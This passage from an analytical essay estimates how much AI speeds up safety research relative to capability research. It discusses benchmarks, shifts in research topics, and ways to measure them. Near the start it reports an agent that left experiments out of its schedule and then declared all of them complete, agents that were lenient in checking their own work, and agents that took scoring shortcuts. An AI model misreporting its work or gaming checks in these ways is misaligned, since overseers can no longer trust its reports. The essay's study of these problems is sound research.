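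Agents can introduce the same bias when they check their own work. Lee and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then used that schedule to check whether it had finished. The check showed 41 of 41 experiments complete. Agents were too lenient in checking their own work in 58 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues inspected.

Human review is not a perfect standard either. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), one study found a correlation of only 0.41 between human reviewers' scores for the same papers. An AI reviewer's scores matched human scores about as closely, with a correlation of 0.42. But the same AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of the two rejected agent-written papers, so its record on human-written papers may be a poor guide to how well it judges AI-written ones.

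### Making safety research checkable

One response is that safety researchers can make uncheckable problems checkable by building benchmarks for known failures or creating model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. AI can then help with more of the work, and a suite of checkable tasks will represent more of the field. If 85% of safety work became checkable, the true ratio in the example would be 1.

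The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment made gains on unseen benchmarks and audits, which provides some support for this response. However, the researchers chose their ten alignment failures partly because benchmarks already existed. This approach works best when the failure is common enough to measure, several independent tests agree, and the improvements also appear in situations nobody optimised for.

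Building the tests takes time too. Wen and colleagues think designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, and Chen and colleagues note that researchers have to update benchmarks as models improve. In the example, suppose new benchmarks make another 15% of safety work checkable, building them takes 5% as many hours as all the safety work took before AI, and AI speeds up the building only 1.1x.

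| Situation | Safety speedup | Speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No new benchmarks | 2.4x | 1.9 |
| The benchmarks work and already exist | 3.3x | 1.4 |
| The benchmarks work, including the time to build them | 2.9x | 1.6 |
| The benchmarks miss the real problem, so researchers also do the work the old way | 2.1x | 2.2 |

A suite of checkable tasks would show a ratio of 1 in all four situations. Reusing the benchmarks would let several projects share the work of building them, but if the benchmarks measure the wrong thing, all of those projects would repeat the mistake.

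Testing on new data doesn't always reveal that mistake. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents found that the most common answer to a maths question was often correct, so they could score well without learning how a weak model can supervise a strong one. Wen and colleagues report that such shortcuts also worked on their separate test data for maths and coding, because the same patterns appeared there.

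Some important failures may also be too rare to work on this way. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect behaviour. This range sensibly leaves room for improvement, but it excludes cases where a model behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%. A model organism could be trained to fail more often, but a method that fixes the planted flaw might not fix one that arose naturally.

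Researchers can test whether a benchmark still represents the problem by asking experts to examine some of the highest-scoring solutions without seeing their scores. If experts reject many of them, the benchmark is measuring progress on something else, and faster gains in its score shouldn't count as a safety speedup. This test works only if experts can recognise a good solution, which is difficult for research without an answer key.

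### Correcting the estimate

The most direct correction is to sample tasks from time logs before deciding how to score them, and to record for each sampled hour whether an automatic test could check the result. With 200 sampled hours per field, an estimate that 60% of safety work can be checked automatically would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and an estimate of 85% for capability work would have a margin of about 5. Even if the speedups on each type of work were known exactly, these margins would allow the ratio in the example to be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.4.

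Logs are probably better than questionnaires for measuring how people divide their working time. In METR's 2026 survey, impossible answers about this were by far the most common data-quality problem.

The analyst can then weight the speedup for each type of work by its share of time. The formula above requires shares from before AI. In the example, current logs would show that checkable work takes up only 38% of capability time and 14% of safety time, because AI has made it so much faster. Using those shares in the formula would wrongly give speedups of 1.7x and 1.3x. With current shares, the analyst should instead take an ordinary weighted average of the speedups:

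$$S = p_{\text{now}}\,s + (1-p_{\text{now}})\,u$$

This gives 4.5x and 2.4x again if researchers still do the same work. If they have moved toward checkable work, it gives their uplift on the new tasks instead.

If nobody has measured the speedup on work that can't be checked automatically, a study should at least report what share of researchers' time goes to that work. It can also calculate the overall speedup under different assumptions about how much AI speeds that work up.

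| | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time without a score | 15% | 40% |
| Speedup on scored work | 10x | 10x |
| Overall speedup if AI doesn't help with unscored work | 4.3x | 2.2x |
| Overall speedup if AI helps equally with unscored work | 10x | 10x |

Dividing 4.3 by 2.2 gives a ratio of 2.0, but the true ratio could be lower, because AI might help with unscored work in one field and not in the other. If each field's speedup could be anywhere in its range, the ratio could be anything from 0.43 to 4.6. If unscored work speeds up equally in both fields, the ratio is between 1 and 2.0.

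The analyst can also calculate how much faster AI would have to make unscored safety work for the two fields to speed up equally. If AI makes unscored capability work 1.1x faster, the answer is about 2.5x. A small trial or a survey of unscored work could help the analyst judge whether that is plausible.

Assuming no speedup on unscored work gives a minimum overall speedup only if AI doesn't slow that work down. If AI slowed unscored safety work as much as it slowed the programmers in METR's first trial (a speedup of 0.84x), the overall safety speedup in the example would be 1.9x, below the supposed minimum of 2.2x.

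## Changes in what researchers choose to study

If AI helps most with work that a program can score, researchers have a reason to do more of that work and less of other work. A field can therefore change direction even if AI speeds up every task in it. Timing tasks won't reveal this change, because it leaves out the tasks researchers have stopped doing.

### A group that changes its mix

In an invented example, a safety group spends half its time on conceptual work and half on building benchmarks. AI speeds up conceptual work 1.1x and benchmark work 5x. The group then moves to 20% conceptual work and 80% benchmark work. Compared with before AI, its output is

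$$\text{benchmarks: } \frac{0.8 \times 5}{0.5} = 8 \qquad\qquad \text{conceptual work: } \frac{0.2 \times 1.1}{0.5} = 0.44$$

Benchmark output rises eightfold and conceptual output falls by 56%, even though no task becomes slower. If the group kept its old split between the two, conceptual output would rise by 10%.

Whether the move was a good idea depends on how well benchmarks can replace conceptual work, which the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ measures. It is high if a benchmark result can settle questions that researchers used to argue about. It is low if a benchmark is useless until somebody has worked out what it should measure. If the even split was right before AI, the best share of time for benchmarks is now

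$$\frac{5^{\sigma-1}}{5^{\sigma-1} + 1.1^{\sigma-1}}$$

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Best share for benchmarks | Value uplift with the old split | Value uplift after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 1.80x | 0.83x |
| 1 | 50% | 2.35x | 1.88x |
| 2 | 82% | 2.70x | 3.05x |
| Unlimited | 100% | 3.05x | 4.22x |

The group chose almost the best possible mix if $\sigma$ is 2. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it should have shifted toward conceptual work instead, because that had become the bottleneck, and its output is now worth less than before it had AI. A survey about current work would find a speedup of 4.22x in every row.

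### Evidence from the natural sciences

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It identified about 311,000 that used AI, from early machine learning to chatbots, by running a language model on titles and abstracts.

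To measure breadth, they converted each paper's title and abstract into a point $p_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew 1,000 papers at random, found the average point $c$, and calculated

$$\text{knowledge extent} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

which is the distance from the centre to the most remote paper. After repeating this 1,000 times for papers with and without AI, they found that the median extent was 4.63% smaller for papers with AI. The gap had the same direction in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another.

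The amount of available data seemed to explain much of the clustering, while a topic's popularity and funding priority explained almost none. *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the researchers describe a feedback loop in which popular problems lead people to build large datasets, the datasets make AI attractive, and the resulting advances draw in more scientists. Benchmarks could play the same part in safety research.

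The loop is hard to escape because individuals benefit from it. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as scientists who did not. A researcher whose career depends on publishing may sensibly move to benchmark work even when the field needs more conceptual work.

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, told Zhao that the study's results should set off "loud alarm bells". *Claims about AI and science* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the numbers context-specific and pointed out that narrowing need not be bad. Hao and colleagues themselves say they can't fully establish causation, and that more overlap may help with replication and practical solutions.

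The 4.63% difference does not show that science has narrowed, because it comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, not a discipline before and after AI. Fewer than 1% of the papers used AI, so a discipline could contain a narrow cluster of AI papers and still cover as many topics as before. Knowledge extent also depends on a single remote paper in each sample, although a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics, gave a consistent result.

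Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found the same clustering in a broader collection of 227 million works. Works that used AI as a method, rather than only mentioning it, were concentrated in a few topics. But *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novel research, including new combinations of existing ideas. For research on AI methods themselves, the association was positive but fairly small.

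Most of this evidence concerns AI used to analyse data, so it is a weak guide to the effects of coding agents. The effect may also reverse as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI favours incremental research by making familiar areas easier to work in, while sufficiently capable AI leads scientists to more novel questions.

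### Machine learning and safety papers

Hao and colleagues excluded computer science, but Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) included it among the five disciplines they studied in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. To track topic diversity, they used 2.5 million full texts to measure how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers overlapped in each year from 2015 to 2025. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It appeared to fall in the health and life sciences after 2022, but most of the decline disappeared when they removed 105 standard phrases, such as those about licensing and authors' contributions.

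The range of topics studied in computer science has narrowed at a nearly constant rate since well before 2022, though the decline has slowed slightly since 2021. A study that only compared papers from before and after language models would wrongly attribute the whole decline to the models.

Language models also changed what machine learning researchers study. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 5 papers on language models in 2022 and 447 in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Researchers would have studied such an important new technology even if it hadn't helped them with their work.

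Safety research has similar trends. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 (the 2026 figures cover two of them). Safety's share rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest safety topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023, before coding agents were in wide use.

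*A genealogy of AI safety* goes back further, listing 323 events such as papers, grants and new organisations. Foundations and strategy made up 67% of events from 2005 to 2013 and 6% from 2024 to 2026. The first period contains only nine events, and the counts partly reflect how thoroughly the compiler searched each period. Still, the move from theory to experiments on real models was already well under way in 2020 and 2021, so AI agents can't have started it.

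Neither analysis isolates the effect of agents. The conference data include 2025 and 2026, but conceptual research mostly appears elsewhere, often in blog posts. The two most clearly conceptual categories, agent foundations and strategy, contain 35 of the 2,328 safety papers. At that rate, if their share halved between 2025 and 2026, their count would fall from about 11 papers to about 8, which could easily happen by chance. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes another possible source, a tagged database of nearly 4,000 papers, but most of them were found through citations, so the database also underrepresents blog posts.

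Even a clear fall in the share of conceptual papers wouldn't prove that researchers had changed direction. If the group in the example had kept its 50/50 split, and its number of papers had risen in line with its output, conceptual papers would still have fallen from 50% to 18% of its total, because benchmark papers had become much quicker to produce.

### What people say about choosing tasks

The most direct evidence comes from programmers. Some participants in METR's follow-up trial said that when they used agents, they attempted different types of tasks that suited AI's strengths. METR considers this a less serious problem for its estimates than participants withholding tasks, but it means that the time people save may not match the value they gain.

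Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher quoted by Willison (2026), used to try out a new idea by building something rough himself or asking a student to run a short test. Now Claude Code gives him a first answer with almost no human effort. He doesn't know how this will affect research in the long term. It could broaden a field by letting people test less promising ideas. But an agent can only give a quick signal on ideas that can be tested quickly, so researchers may pursue those and drop the others.

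In public, safety researchers have mostly discussed what people should work on, rather than how agents have changed what they work on. Africa thinks that as research becomes easier to carry out, senior researchers who can set directions become much more valuable, and that the field should stop funding capacity for implementation. In the example, this advice suits someone who believes $\sigma$ is low.

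### Whether the shift is sensible

Carlsmith gives a reason to accept a temporary move toward experiments. He thinks automating empirical alignment research would help a great deal with automating the rest. If he is right, the group that moved to 20/80 might be building tools that will later speed up its conceptual work.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that ordinary experiments already depend on conceptual work, because that is how researchers discover they aren't measuring what they think they are. The commenter expects some of the empirical alignment research Carlsmith has in mind to contain this error. If the commenter is right, a group that neglects conceptual work will produce more benchmarks but know less about what the scores mean.

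Most arguments that a model is safe rest on a chain of assumptions, and *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* suggests that researchers automate work on the earliest ones first. For example, a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested, so researchers need to measure that awareness before they rely on other evaluations. By this standard, moving to benchmark work is sensible if the benchmarks support the next step in the argument, but it is a mistake if researchers chose them only because agents build them quickly.

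To help decide between the two readings, a company could list the conceptual projects its staff dropped and record what became of each question. The shift was probably sensible if easy experiments answered most of the questions, but probably not if nobody is working on them and later projects still depend on the answers. The company could also track what share of new benchmarks turn out to measure the wrong thing. A rising share would suggest that conceptual work has become the bottleneck.

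Experts could also compare the least valuable benchmark project that the group started with the best conceptual project that it didn't, and judge which would have been worth more per hour of researchers' time with AI. If the group chose its mix of projects well, the two should be worth about the same. If the conceptual project is usually worth more, the group has moved too far toward benchmark projects. Experts often disagree about the value of conceptual work, so this would take several raters and many pairs of projects.

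### Designs that measure direction

In one design, before getting access to a new AI, each researcher lists the projects she plans for the next six months. She estimates the hours each will take and rates its importance. Six months later, the company compares the plan with what she did. The ratings show whether she dropped minor projects or the ones she had considered most important.

Plans also change for other reasons, so the company needs a comparison group. If conceptual work falls from 50% to 20% of hours in teams with the new AI, and from 50% to 40% in teams still waiting for it, the AI accounts for about 20 percentage points of the 30-point drop. Since nearly all researchers already use some AI, this comparison measures the effect of the newest model or a larger allowance of agents.

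An easier method is to classify past projects by topic, using the same categories for every year. The classifier should use project plans and time records, because abstracts can be misleading. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that papers written with AI help each covered fewer topics and used language more typical of those topics. That could reflect less varied research, or only clearer and more conventional writing.

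Classification errors also make a shift look smaller. If a classifier correctly labels 85% of the hours in each category, a real shift of 30 percentage points appears as 21. Experts should therefore label a sample by hand to correct the result.

A company could also combine its outputs in an index whose weights reflect their value before AI, so that benchmarks don't gain weight merely because there are more of them. Even with fixed weights, the result depends on the type of average. With equal weights on the example's two outputs (8 and 0.44), an ordinary average gives 4.22, a geometric mean gives 1.88, and a harmonic mean gives 0.83. These are the value uplifts in the last column of the earlier table for unlimited $\sigma$, 1 and 0.5, respectively. Choosing an average therefore means assuming how well one kind of work replaces the other, and using an ordinary average means treating them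 as interchangeable. It makes sense to publish the separate outputs along with the index.

The best evidence would come from a trial that gives randomly chosen teams early access to a new model and measures what they choose to study. Participants in METR's follow-up withheld some tasks, which biased its results. This is less of a problem here because avoiding certain tasks is part of what the trial measures. The trial would need to last several months, since teams change their agendas slowly. It should also cover the whole organisation's work, in case one team picks up the questions that another drops.

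If the change in a team's share of conceptual work typically varies by 15 percentage points for other reasons (a guess), detecting an average effect of 15 points would take about 16 teams with early access and 16 without. Testing whether the effect differs by 15 points between safety and capability teams would take about 125 teams in all. Few companies have that many, so several would have to pool their results.

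### The same designs for capability teams

Capability teams can also narrow their work, for instance by tuning existing training methods instead of exploring new ones. Suppose a capability team spends 80% of its time on tuning and 20% on exploration. It then adopts AI, which speeds up tuning 5x and exploration 1.1x, and the team shifts to 95% tuning and 5% exploration. The table compares this team with the safety group.

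| Measure | Capability team | Safety group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on new tasks | 4.81x | 4.22x | 1.14 |
| Geometric index with pre-AI weights | 3.21x | 1.88x | 1.71 |
| The same index if neither had changed its mix | 3.69x | 2.35x | 1.58 |

AI helps safety and capability teams almost equally when measured on their current tasks. The index shows a much larger gap, which changes in the teams' mix of tasks widened slightly. If only capability teams changed their mix, the ratio on the index would fall to 1.37, so a comparison has to track changes in what researchers study in both fields.

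The same shift may do more lasting damage in safety research because some of its areas are so small. If one laboratory stops exploring new training methods, others will probably continue. But the conference data contain only 27 papers on agent foundations in eight years, so an area like that could be left almost empty if a few researchers switched topics.
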